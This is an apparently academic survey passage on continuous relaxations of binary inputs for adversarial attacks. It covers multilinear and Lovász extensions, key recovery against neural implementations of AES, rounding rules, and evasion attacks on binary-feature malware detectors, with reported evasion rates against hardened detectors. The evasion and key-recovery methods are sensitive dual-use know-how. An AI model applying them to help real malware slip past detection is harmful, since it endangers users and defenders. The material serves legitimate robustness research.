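The sum runs over all bit strings b. Such a polynomial is unique because two points determine a straight line. The values of f at the bit strings determine F along every edge of the cube, its values on the edges determine it on every face, and so on inwards.

The product in the formula is the probability of drawing the string b when each bit is drawn independently and bit i is 1 with probability xᵢ, so F(x) is the expected output of f on randomly drawn bits. *Neural Set Function Extensions* (Karalias, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes it this way in a search for methods to put discrete functions inside neural networks. For XOR at x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, the probability of drawing 10 is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the probability of drawing 01 is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The expected output is their sum, 0.54, which matches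 x + y − 2xy.

The slope of F at bit i is the expected change in f when that bit switches from 0 to 1 and the others are random. If the others are all set to 0 or 1, nothing is random, and the slope is exactly the change in f from the switch. The straight-through estimator only approximates this change.

### The agreement condition

Gate formulas are one way of building a replacement function, and an attacker facing a different operation needs a rule for judging candidates. Foth and colleagues propose three principles for relaxing graph models. Principle I is the agreement condition. If f is the real model, f̃ the relaxed model and A the table of bits that records a graph's edges, then

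f̃(A) = f(A) for every A whose entries are all 0 or 1

Suppose a malware detector uses four features that an attacker may add to a program. Features a and b are two ways of opening a window, and c and d are two ways of printing. The detector computes the score (a OR b) + (c OR d) and lets a program through if the score is 2. The program starts with none of the features (0000), and the attacker may add at most two.

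An attacker who replaces OR with x + y gets the right output for three of the four pairs of bits, but gets 2 instead of 1 when both bits are 1.

| Bits a, b, c, d | Real score | Score using x + y | Score using x + y − xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At 1100 the relaxed score is 2, so the attack stops and reports success, but the real detector still blocks the program. The slopes at 1000 are also misleading. The formula x + y has a slope of 1 for each of the three remaining bits, which doesn't favor c over b. The correct formula has a slope of 1 − a = 0 for b and 1 for c.

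An attacker should always run the real detector on the final bits, because this would expose the false success. But by then the search has used up its flips, and the check doesn't show which bits to change instead.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues require only that the surrogate be similar to the original function, because the forward pass stays exact. If x + y were used only in the backward pass, the forward pass at 1100 would give the real score of 1, and the attack would continue. The surrogate's slopes would still be poor and could waste steps, but they couldn't produce a false success. This is why BPDA could break thermometer encoding even though the surrogate's values were often far from the true bits.

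Agreement also constrains the slopes of a replacement function. If f̃ is correct when a bit is 0 and when it is 1, its average slope between the two must equal the real effect of switching the bit on. For example, x and x² both equal the bit at 0 and 1. The slope of x is always 1, while the slope of x² rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Close values alone don't constrain slopes this way, because a function can stay within 0.01 of another everywhere and still have arbitrarily steep wiggles.

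An attacker needs the surrogate to agree with the original function only on valid inputs. In a one-hot block, where exactly one bit may be on, the surrogate's value at 110 doesn't matter. Karalias and colleagues assign forbidden sets an infinite value and require agreement only where the value is finite. Principle I is broader than necessary because it covers every graph made of bits, including those over the flip budget.

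Even Foth and colleagues do not fully meet this condition. One of their target models describes each node using eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the whole graph. Eigenvectors can change abruptly when an edge changes very slightly, so they estimate the change with a first-order (straight-line) approximation from the original graph. The relaxed model is exact at the original graph but only approximate at altered ones, which are the graphs an attacker wants to evaluate.

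### Continuity and efficiency

Principle II requires the relaxed model to be continuous (no jumps) and differentiable almost everywhere. Foth and colleagues explain the second requirement by comparison with ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks. ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x, and undefined at 0. Networks still train well because the input to ReLU is rarely exactly 0, and when it is, software can use the slope from either side (PyTorch uses 0).

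That reassurance is weaker for binary inputs, because an attack usually starts from a bit string and a surrogate can have a kink at that point. For example, the function |x − y|, which equals XOR on bits, has a kink wherever x = y, including at 00 and 11.

The principle also permits slopes of zero. For example, a ramp can stay at 0 until x = 0.49, climb to 1 at x = 0.51 and stay there. This ramp is continuous, has only two kinks and gives the correct values at x = 0 and x = 1. But it is flat over 98% of the interval between them, so an attack that starts at either end gets no gradient from it, just as with a threshold.

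Principle III requires that the relaxed model not need much more time or memory than the real one. An attack evaluates the relaxed model and its gradient at every step, so any slowdown affects the whole run. This requirement rules out some surrogates that would be ideal by the other two principles, such as the multilinear extension of most networks.

### Four surrogates for XOR

Many functions can satisfy the agreement condition for the same discrete operation. These four all match XOR on bits:

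| x, y | x + y − 2xy | \|x − y\| | (x − y)² | min(x + y, 2 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four functions are continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and quick to compute, so the three principles cannot be used to choose between them. Their values at the centre of the square range from 0 to 1.

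The last one can mislead an attacker who wants XOR to be 1. It already reaches its maximum at (0.5, 0.5), so the attack cannot improve it further, although neither bit is decided. Rounding both values up gives 11, where XOR is 0. The centre is a false optimum, a fractional point that scores as high as a valid solution but may not round to a valid solution.

Foth and colleagues leave open how to define the best relaxation and how to measure how close a given relaxation comes to it. But two guarantees for the multilinear extension have short proofs.

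### Why the multilinear extension has no better fractional optimum

Let M be the largest value that f takes on any bit string. F(x) is an average of the values of f, weighted by the probability p(b) of drawing each string b. No average can exceed the largest value in it:

F(x) = Σ_b p(b) · f(b) ≤ Σ_b p(b) · M = M

F also reaches M at an optimal bit string, so the relaxed problem and the original one have the same maximum. If F equals M at a fractional point, every string that could be drawn there has value M and is therefore optimal.

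The second guarantee is that the coordinates can be set to bits one at a time without lowering F. With the other coordinates fixed, F is linear in xᵢ, so it is highest at one end of xᵢ's range, and xᵢ is moved to that end. After n such moves every coordinate is a bit and F equals f, so the value of f at the final bit string is at least the value of F at the fractional starting point.

The loss L = 3a + 2b − 4ab, used earlier for a two-feature detector, is already multilinear. From a = 0.4, b = 0.5, its value changes as follows.

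| Order | Start | First bit fixed | Second bit fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1.4 | a = 1 gives 2 | b = 0 gives 3 |
| b, then a | 1.4 | b = 1 gives 1.6 | a = 0 gives 2 |

The value rises at every step in both orders, but the second order ends at 01, which is worth 2, although the best string is worth 3. The procedure never lowers the value, but it doesn't always find the best string.

Both guarantees assume that every bit string is allowed, which is not true under a flip budget. Suppose f is 4 when two particular bits are both flipped and 0 otherwise, and the budget is one flip. Capping the sum of the flip probabilities at one still permits 0.5 for each bit. The expected value is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, because a quarter of the draws flip both bits. Every string within the budget has f = 0, so the relaxed optimum is higher than any value the attacker can achieve.

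### The "no bad minima" result

Karalias and colleagues prove a version of the first guarantee for a larger family of functions. Their extensions, like F, are expected values of f over randomly drawn bit strings. The draws must average to x, and their probabilities must change continuously with x, but the bits need not be independent. Their result, which they call "no bad minima", is that the extension has the same minimum as f and that every point that reaches it is a weighted average of bit strings that minimize f. The proof is the averaging argument above with the inequality reversed. Applying the result to −f gives the corresponding guarantee for maxima.

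The family includes |x − y|. When x is at least y, we can draw 10 with probability x − y, 11 with probability y, and 00 otherwise. The mean of these draws is (x, y), and their XOR is 1 with probability x − y. This construction is a case of the Lovász extension, a standard tool in optimisation.

It also includes min(x + y, 2 − x − y), the surrogate with the false optimum. At (0.5, 0.5), the draw is 10 half the time and 01 half the time, so XOR is always 1. This point lies midway between the two best strings and ties with them. The theorem allows this because "no bad minima" only rules out fractional points that score better than every bit string.

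Such a tie is harmless if the attacker knows the distribution. To get a discrete answer, Karalias and colleagues take the best string that the distribution can draw, which here would be 10 or 01. The tie causes trouble when the attacker ignores the distribution and decides each bit separately. Fixing x at either 0 or 1 from the centre lowers this surrogate from 1 to 0.5. With a multilinear function, the two choices can never both lower the value.

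The multilinear formula, x + y − 2xy, is also safe whether the attacker wants XOR to be 1 or 0. The attacker wants it to be 0 when a later layer gives XOR a negative weight. At (0.5, 0.5), |x − y| is 0, but fixing x at 0 or 1 raises it to 0.5. The multilinear formula stays at 0.5 when x is fixed, and setting y equal to x then lowers it to 0.

The surrogate (x − y)² is not in the family. If draws average to (0.5, 0), the first bit is on half the time and the second is always off, so the expected XOR is 0.5, but (x − y)² gives 0.25. The surrogate still never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 only at 10 and 01. Belonging to the family is enough to prevent fractional points from beating the best string, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

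### What the exact extension costs

The formula for F has one term for each bit string, so computing it directly takes 2^n runs of the model, which is about a million for 20 bits and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. An attacker who could do that many runs would not need F, because they could pick the best bit string from the results.

F is easier to compute for some functions. Karalias and colleagues mention graph cut, which counts the edges between two groups of nodes. If a bit records each node's group, an edge contributes 1 when the bits at its ends differ, so the cut is a sum of XORs. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so F is the sum of x + y − 2xy over the edges. F is also easy to compute for a detector that adds up the results of short rules, because a rule that reads five bits needs only 32 evaluations. A typical neural network mixes all its inputs in non-linear units,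 so it cannot be split up like this.

An attack can also estimate F by averaging the model's output over random strings. If the output is 0 or 1, then 100 draws give a typical error of up to 0.05. But the attack needs the slope at every bit at every step, and the effect of a single bit is often smaller than this error.

The Lovász extension takes much less computation than F. Evaluating it involves sorting the coordinates from largest to smallest, switching the bits on in that order, and running the model after each switch. For 1,000 bits this takes about 1,001 runs per step, which is feasible but about as many as trying every flip separately.

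Most attacks therefore skip these constructions and run the network itself on fractional inputs. If the network can process them, this meets all three principles with no extra work. The relaxed and real models agree on valid inputs because they are the same network. However, the guarantees about optima no longer hold unless the network is its own multilinear extension, as a purely linear model is.

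Two small networks show how much can go wrong between the bits:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) = |x − y|

1 − ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(1 − x − y) = min(x + y, 2 − x − y)

Both functions compute XOR on bits, so no test on binary data could distinguish them. But at (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. A network trained only on bits could resemble either one, because the training loss is never computed on values between 0 and 1.

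A network can also have a higher output at a fractional input than at any bit string. The function 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so flipping the bit doesn't change the real output. At x = 0.5 the function is 1. An attack on the relaxed model would move the bit to 0.5 and raise the output to 1, but rounding the bit would return the output to 0.

### Neural ciphers that fail on non-binary inputs

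Knowing that two functions agree on bits tells us little about whether they agree on other inputs. Cryptography offers a clear example. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a block of bits. AES-128, a widely used standard, uses a 128-bit key to turn 128 bits of plaintext into 128 bits of ciphertext. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer et al., 2026) examines whether a cipher stays secure when it is implemented as a neural network and an attacker can send the network any real numbers.

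The natural way to write AES as a network uses |x − y| for XOR and "corner functions" for other small functions. Each corner function is 1 at one bit string and 0 at all the others. For example, the corner function for 101 is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). Sums of corner functions can reproduce any truth table. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk about the same work, Shamir says the network gives the correct output on bits and "computes something weird otherwise".

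AES first XORs each plaintext bit x with a key bit k. To find k, the attacker sets x to 0.1 and then to −0.1, keeping the other bits fixed, and compares the two ciphertexts.

| Key bit | \|x − k\| at x = 0.1 | \|x − k\| at x = −0.1 | Ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | identical |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | usually different |

When k is 0, the rest of the network receives the same number both times, so the outputs must match. When k is 1, it receives two different numbers, and the later rounds of the cipher usually carry the difference through to the output. The attack's work grows in proportion to the number of key bits, whereas the work of guessing the key doubles with every bit. The attack succeeded every time Gerault and colleagues tested it on the full cipher. In a sample run published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), it recovered all 128 bits of a random key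 using 512 pairs of inputs.

Limiting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the value −0.1 but doesn't protect the cipher. After the XOR, AES passes each group of eight bits through a lookup table called the S-box. Suppose all eight inputs to the table move slightly inwards, from 0 to ε and from 1 to 1 − ε. A corner function that was 1 falls to 1 − 8ε, and one that was 0 stays at 0. The output is therefore unchanged only if all eight output bits are 0, which happens for just one input, 01010010. The attacker tries different plaintexts until the shift no longer changes the ciphertext, which reveals that the table's input is 01010010. XORing this input with the plaintext gives eight bits of the key. The sample run for this case used 4,096 pairs, or 256 possible values for each of 16 groups.

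Shamir also gives a search problem where real-valued inputs give an exponential advantage. A hidden corner function of n bits is 1 at a single unknown string and 0 at every other. With binary inputs, each 0 rules out only one string, so an attacker needs up to about 2^n tries. With real inputs, the attacker starts at the centre, where every coordinate is 0.5, and raises one coordinate by n. The output is positive if that bit of the hidden string is 1, and 0 if not. Finding a 20-bit string this way takes 20 queries, compared with up to about a million with binary inputs.

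Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected network that outputs 0 whenever any input is in a middle zone, roughly from 0.33 to 0.66. Otherwise, it rounds the inputs to bits before they reach the cipher. The zone is necessary because no continuous network can turn every input into an exact 0 or 1, as Shamir notes in a later version of the talk.

The team proved the design secure for exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protected network fails to round to a bit, and used it to recover the first round key of AES-128 in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested. Limiting inputs to between 0 and 1 before the rounding step blocks this attack, but Kim and Lee leave open whether a proof can cover the whole design at finite precision.

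It is less clear how much of a longer key the attacks can recover. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports recovering the full key of unprotected networks for all three AES key sizes, with a 100% success rate over 1,000 random keys. Kim and Lee, writing five months later, say the known attacks recover only the first round key, which is the entire key for AES-128 but half of it for AES-256. Both papers are preprints.

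### When the final input must be bits

In the cipher attacks, the real system accepts fractions such as −0.1, so bit strings are a tiny part of what the attacker may send. Two functions that agree on bits may therefore differ on most valid inputs. Shamir calls it unreasonable to assume that an attacker will send only bits.

For a malware detector, the assumption is reasonable. A program either calls a function or doesn't, so the software that extracts its features always produces a 0 or a 1. The attacker may run a relaxed copy of the detector on fractional inputs while searching, but can submit only a real program. Odd behaviour between 0 and 1 can therefore mislead the attacker's search, but it can't make the deployed detector misclassify a program.

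The distinction depends on where the bits come from. If an online service accepts feature values directly and never checks them, an attacker could send 0.5 for a feature that should be 0 or 1. The service would have the same problem as the neural cipher. Ordinary code placed before the network can reject any value that isn't exactly 0 or 1, because code, unlike a continuous network, can implement a sharp yes-or-no test.

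## Turning fractional solutions back into bits

An attack on a relaxed model produces fractional values, but the real detector accepts only bits, so the attacker needs a rule for rounding the values.

### Four fractions and three rounding rules

Suppose a detector computes 1.5 − n, where n is the number of features the attacker has added, and flags the program when the result is positive. Adding any two features evades detection. A relaxed attack sets four features to 0.45 each. They add up to 1.8, so the score is −0.3 and the relaxed detector does not flag the program.

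Thresholding at 0.5 turns all four values into 0, so the score returns to 1.5 and the real detector flags the program. The fractions worked only together, but the threshold rounds each one separately. A threshold of 0.4 adds all four features, which evades the detector but makes twice as many changes as necessary. No threshold adds exactly two, because the four values are equal.

Random rounding treats each value as a probability, so each feature has a 45% chance of being added. A draw fails if it adds no features (0.55⁴ = 0.09) or only one (4 × 0.45 × 0.55³ = 0.30), so it succeeds with probability 0.61. An attacker who makes five draws and tests each on the real detector succeeds with probability 0.99. If a flip budget limits the attacker to adding two features, only draws with exactly two succeed, and the probabilities fall to 0.37 for one draw and 0.90 for five.

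The attacker can also rank the features by how far the relaxed attack moved them, add them one at a time, and run the real detector after each addition. The features are tied here, so any order works. Adding one feature gives a score of 0.5 and adding a second gives −0.5, so the attacker stops. The procedure for fixing bits one at a time without loss would also succeed on this linear score, but it would add all four features because it has no stopping rule.

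### Four attacks on binary malware features

Al-Dujaili and colleagues built two attacks that round the output of the multi-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Both start from the original program's bits and take 50 steps. Each step moves every feature up or down by 0.02, depending on the sign of its slope, and keeps it between 0 and 1. After the last step, the deterministic version, dFGSM, sets a bit to 1 if its value is above a fixed threshold. The randomized version, rFGSM, uses the random rounding described above, drawing a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. Because the attacker may only add features, both attacks then restore any original feature that the rounding removed. They keep the result if its loss is higher than the original's.

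The other two attacks use only bit strings and need no rounding. Bit Gradient Ascent (BGA) computes the gradient at the current bits and flips bit j if

(1 − 2xⱼ) · ∂L/∂xⱼ ≥ ‖∇L‖₂ / √m

where m is the number of features. The factor 1 − 2xⱼ is 1 for a bit that is off and −1 for a bit that is on, so the left side estimates how much the flip would raise the loss. The right side is the root-mean-square slope. If four absent features have slopes of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, the right side is √14.25 / 2 = 1.89, and BGA adds the first two features together. Bit Coordinate Ascent (BCA) flips only the bit with the largest estimated gain, which here is the first. Both restore the original features after every step and finally return the bit string with the highest loss among those they visited.

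As printed, both formulas can get stuck. Suppose a feature already in the program has a slope of −10 and three absent features each have a slope of 1. The estimated gain from removing the existing feature is 10, and the BGA threshold is √103 / 2 = 5.07, so both attacks select only that feature. The add-only rule then puts it back, leaving the bits unchanged, and every later step does the same, even though adding any of the three absent features would have raised the loss.

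Al-Dujaili's team tested the attacks on networks that take 22,761 bits as input, one for each Windows function a program might call. The table gives the percentage of 3,800 malicious test programs that each network missed. The last column shows results for an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time according to its effect on the benign output.

| Network | Unmodified | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
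|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Trained against dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Trained against rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Trained against BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Trained against BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Training against rFGSM gave the best protection overall. The team attributes this to the variety of training inputs, since random rounding produced about four times as many distinct malicious inputs as the original data contained. The network still missed 35% of programs altered by Grosse's attack, which it had not been trained on.

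BCA's 41.7% is surprisingly low. In a two-class network, the feature that most raises the benign output also most raises the loss, so BCA and Grosse's attack should choose nearly the same additions. The flaw in the formula may explain the gap. It would also fit the team's finding that training against BCA produced almost no new distinct inputs, which would happen if the attack usually returned the original program.

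### A comparison in which rounding made no difference

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) ran the same attacks on two Android malware detectors. One used 500 of the roughly 550,000 features in Drebin, a standard collection of Android apps. The other used 330 features that record which permissions an app requests, and its dataset had only 398 apps. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each detector.

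| Attack | 500 Drebin features | 330 permission features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| dFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 |
| rFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 |
| BGA | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| BCA | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Grosse | 32.8 | 100.0 |

They concluded that "the rounding scheme employed matters little". The step size may explain this. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to exactly 1, so a feature whose slope is positive at every step ends at 1, and one whose slope is negative at every step ends at 0. Neither rounding rule changes those values. The rules can give different results only for features whose slopes change sign during the attack. For example, a threshold of 0.5 always adds a feature that ends at 0.6, while random rounding adds it only 60% of the time.

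The two rules did give different results on Al-Dujaili's hardened networks. Random rounding did better than thresholding against the network trained on dFGSM (21.1% to 6.4%) and worse against the one trained on BGA (17.8% to 39.6%). The first difference is partly because that network had trained on thresholded examples.

The Drebin results also show that a better rounding threshold would not have been enough. Grosse's attack succeeded more than twice as often as dFGSM and changed fewer features on average (1.89 compared with 7.16). It recomputes the gradient after each addition and can stop as soon as the detector misclassifies the sample, whereas dFGSM adds its features all at once and may include some that work against each other.

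BGA had no effect on either detector, although it had evaded Al-Dujaili's ordinary network 99.7% of the time. The number of features, m, may partly explain this. An existing feature with a slope of −10 raises the BGA threshold to at least 10/√m, which is 0.07 for 22,761 features but 0.45 for 500, so absent features with modest slopes are more likely to fall below the threshold on the smaller detector.

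### Projection onto the flip budget

None of these four attacks has a flip budget. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) included one in their attack on graphs in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Like Foth and colleagues, they relax the edge flips to probabilities that sum to at most the budget, k.

A gradient step can break this limit, so the attack follows it with a projection. The projection first clips all values to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still above k, it returns to the unclipped values a and computes

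sᵢ = min( max( aᵢ − μ, 0 ), 1 )

where μ is the single positive number that makes the new values add up to k. Suppose the budget is one flip and a step produces 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 1.9. Subtracting μ = 0.3 and clipping gives 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. This is the nearest point within the budget. It also eliminates the smaller values, which dividing everything by 1.9 would not do.

The attacker finds μ by bisection. Because the total falls as μ rises, the attacker can try the midpoint of an interval that must contain μ, keep the half that contains it, and repeat. In this example the interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and eleven halvings narrow it to less than 0.001. Each trial only requires clipping and adding the values, so the projection takes little time compared with running the model.

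After the last step, the attack draws K random bit strings, using the final values as probabilities. It discards any draw over the budget and keeps the one that damages the model most. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a budget of one, 52% of draws flip exactly one edge, 24% flip neither, and 24% flip both and are discarded. When the probabilities add up to the budget, at most half of all draws can exceed it, so the chance that all of 20 draws exceed it is at most one in a million.

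Recent graph attacks do this last step in different ways. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) also draws K candidates within the budget and keeps the one on which the detector performs worst. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) samples the flips from the final probabilities, and *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes the m largest values, where m is the budget.

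Taking the largest values always stays within the budget and needs no repeated trials, but it can combine flips that cancel each other. For the two-feature detector with loss L = 3a + 2b − 4ab, if the relaxed values are 0.9 and 0.6 and the budget is two, this rule selects both features, which gives a loss of 1. Random draws select a alone 36% of the time, which gives a loss of 3.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) keeps latent variables and rounds once at the end, so that rounding doesn't erase small steps. It calls rounding at every step standard PGD, but Xu and colleagues' projection leaves the values fractional until the final draws.

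### Prioritized Binary Rounding

The 2025 Android evaluation described earlier calls its more careful rounding rule Prioritized Binary Rounding. It is a version of the ranked procedure in the opening example:

1. Start from the original bits and run the detector. If it already considers the program benign, stop.
2. Measure how far the relaxed attack moved each feature, and discard features that moved less than a set minimum.
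3. Sort the rest from the largest move to the smallest.
4. Flip the next feature in the direction the attack moved it and run the detector again.
5. Stop as soon as the detector considers the program benign. Otherwise, return to step 4 until the list runs out.

According to the paper's description, the order also depends on each feature's importance to the detector, but its algorithm listing sorts only by the size of the move. The detector's outputs affect only when the algorithm stops.

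Prioritized rounding always succeeds when ordinary rounding does, provided the minimum move is no more than 0.5. Ordinary rounding flips exactly the features that moved by more than 0.5, and these come first in the sorted list. Prioritized rounding therefore either reaches the same bit string or stops earlier with fewer changes. It may have to run the detector once for every feature on the list.

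Prioritized rounding has no such guarantee against random rounding. Suppose the two-feature attack needs a loss of 3, which only a alone provides, and the relaxed values are 0.6 for a and 0.9 for b. Prioritized rounding tries b alone, then both features, and fails. A random draw picks a alone with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so 50 draws would find it about 95% of the time.

### Building sparsity into the attack

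Rounding is easier when the relaxed attack has made a few large changes instead of many small ones. The σ-binary attack, from the same evaluation, encourages this by adding a penalty to its objective:

(1/d) · Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here d is the number of features, δᵢ is the change to feature i, and σ is a small positive constant (unrelated to the logistic function). Each term is 0 if the feature is unchanged and close to 1 if the change is large, so the sum approximates the number of changed features and still has a gradient.

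In the opening example, four features at 0.45 and two features at 0.9 both add up to 1.8 and get the same score from the relaxed detector. The table compares them under the new penalty (with σ set to 0.01 for illustration) and under the squared size of the change, which the older Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimizes.

| Relaxed solution | Sum of squares | Approximate count, σ = 0.01 | Features added by a threshold of 0.5 |
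|---|---|---|---|
| Four features at 0.45 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Two features at 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 2 |

The CW penalty is lower for the four fractions, which ordinary rounding destroys, while the σ-binary penalty is lower for the two nearly complete changes. It also shrinks small changes towards zero and barely affects those that are almost complete, because its slope is steeper for small changes. With σ at 0.01, the slope of a feature's term is 5 at a change of 0.1 but only 0.02 at a change of 1.

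The penalty still leaves some small changes, so the attack removes any below a cutoff. It raises the cutoff while the fractional solution evades the detector and lowers it when the solution fails. At every step, it also applies prioritized rounding to a copy of the fractional solution and stores the successful bit string with the fewest changes.

An outer loop adjusts the weight of the evasion terms by binary search. Once the search converges, the attack varies how far past the detector's decision boundary it aims. The fractional solution with the lowest loss doesn't necessarily round to the best bit string, and changing this distance lets the attack try other nearby solutions.

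### The MalScan experiments

The σ-binary team tested its attack on MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, using the 10,000 most common Drebin features. It reports attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, more than the roughly 2,317 expected from a random fifth of the collection's 11,583 malicious apps. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps.

One of the eight detectors was an ordinary neural network (DNN). Four others (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) added a second detector to look for signs of an attack. AT-rFGSM was trained against the randomized rounding attack from Al-Dujaili's team, AT-MaxMA against a mixture of attacks, and PAD-SMA combined adversarial training with a second detector. The attacker knew about every component, and an app flagged by either detector counted as caught.

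| Detector | Evaded with at most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |

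A second detector alone therefore gave almost no protection. Adversarial training forced attackers to make more changes, but few apps stayed detectable when the number of changes was unlimited. It also raised the share of harmless apps flagged, from 3.13% for the ordinary network to 9.61% for AT-MaxMA and 10.43% for PAD-SMA.

AT-MaxMA was the most robust defence against attackers limited to 10 or 50 changes, while PAD-SMA did slightly better against unlimited ones. PAD-SMA relies heavily on the attacker not knowing about its second detector. When the attack targeted only the main detector, the second caught most of the altered apps and 3.32% got through. When the attack took both into account, 94.56% got through.

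The team also converted the fractional results of older attacks to bits with prioritized rounding. The following success rates have no limit on changes.

| Attack | DNN | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100% | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD with a squared-size (ℓ2) step | 100% | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-zero, an earlier sparse attack | 100% | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
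| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

CW does badly because it stops close to the decision boundary, where a small rounding error can undo its success. PGD goes further past the boundary, so it tolerates larger rounding errors. Against PAD-SMA, the gap between them is 43 percentage points, even though both used the same rounding rule.

### When the rounding rule matters

These results are compatible with the finding of Podschwadt and Takabi, who compared two ways of rounding the output of FGSM. That attack's values tend to end at or near 0 and 1, so rounding had little to change. The Android evaluation measured its 49.45% success rate with ordinary rounding on CW, which makes many small changes. The earlier bound on rounding loss predicts this pattern, since it shrinks as the relaxed solution approaches whole numbers.

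The MalScan comparison of rounding rules supports this explanation. On the undefended network, σ-zero with prioritized rounding performed almost as well as its fractional solution. All the rounding rules weakened CW more, though prioritized rounding weakened it least. Random rounding did worst on σ-zero's solutions, possibly because it can drop one of the few changes the attack needs.

The two studies also tested different kinds of rule. Fixed and random thresholds set all the bits without running the detector. Prioritized rounding runs the detector after every flip, so part of its advantage comes from extra search. Podschwadt and Takabi did not test a rule of that kind, so their finding can't be extended to it.

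### Feature vectors that match no program

A list of bits can fool a detector without corresponding to any software. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker who changes a feature vector must still turn it back into an executable program that does its malicious work.

Some studies may report results on inputs that are still fractional. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) reports that PGD with changes of at most 0.10 reduced the F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, by 68 to 84%. If the features are bits, this drop would have been measured on inputs that no app could produce, and rounding those inputs would undo every change.

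Linked features are a further difficulty. Li and colleagues worked with a dataset in which features record single system calls and sequences of two or three consecutive calls. Suppose a program calls open, write and close, in that order, and the attacker inserts a call to read after open. This one edit changes seven bits:

| | Bits switched on | Bits switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls | read | |
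| Pairs | open–read, read–write | open–write |
| Triples | open–read–write, read–write–close | open–write–close |

A rule that rounds each bit separately could switch on the open–read bit but leave the read bit off, which is impossible in a real program. The example also shows that adding code can remove features, so the add-only rule is reasonable for bits that record whether a call occurs anywhere but wrong for bits that record sequences.

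The rule can also be too strict. An attacker may be able to rewrite a program so that it does the same thing without a suspicious call, so Li's group allows both additions and removals. Podschwadt and Takabi consider removal much harder in practice, because the attacker has to find another way to implement the same behaviour. Prioritized rounding, as listed, can switch features off as well as on. The median of four changes on MalScan therefore counts edits to a feature vector, and making those edits in a working app may take more effort or be impossible.

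One way to avoid the problem is to alter the program first and then extract its features. *MalGuise*, an attack used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), searches over changes to executable files, and the paper trains detectors on the features of the files that evaded detection. These examples come from real programs but are slower to produce. PGD can create new examples during each training step, while the paper had to generate the *MalGuise* files in advance by attacking an undefended detector.

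*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) likewise mutates malicious programs before extracting their features. Its harder test then adds random noise to 10% of the feature groups, which reduces the ordinary detector's detection rate to 94.77%, while a detector designed to tolerate noise still catches 99.86% of the malware. Because the noise is added directly to the features, the inputs in the harder test no longer all come from real programs.

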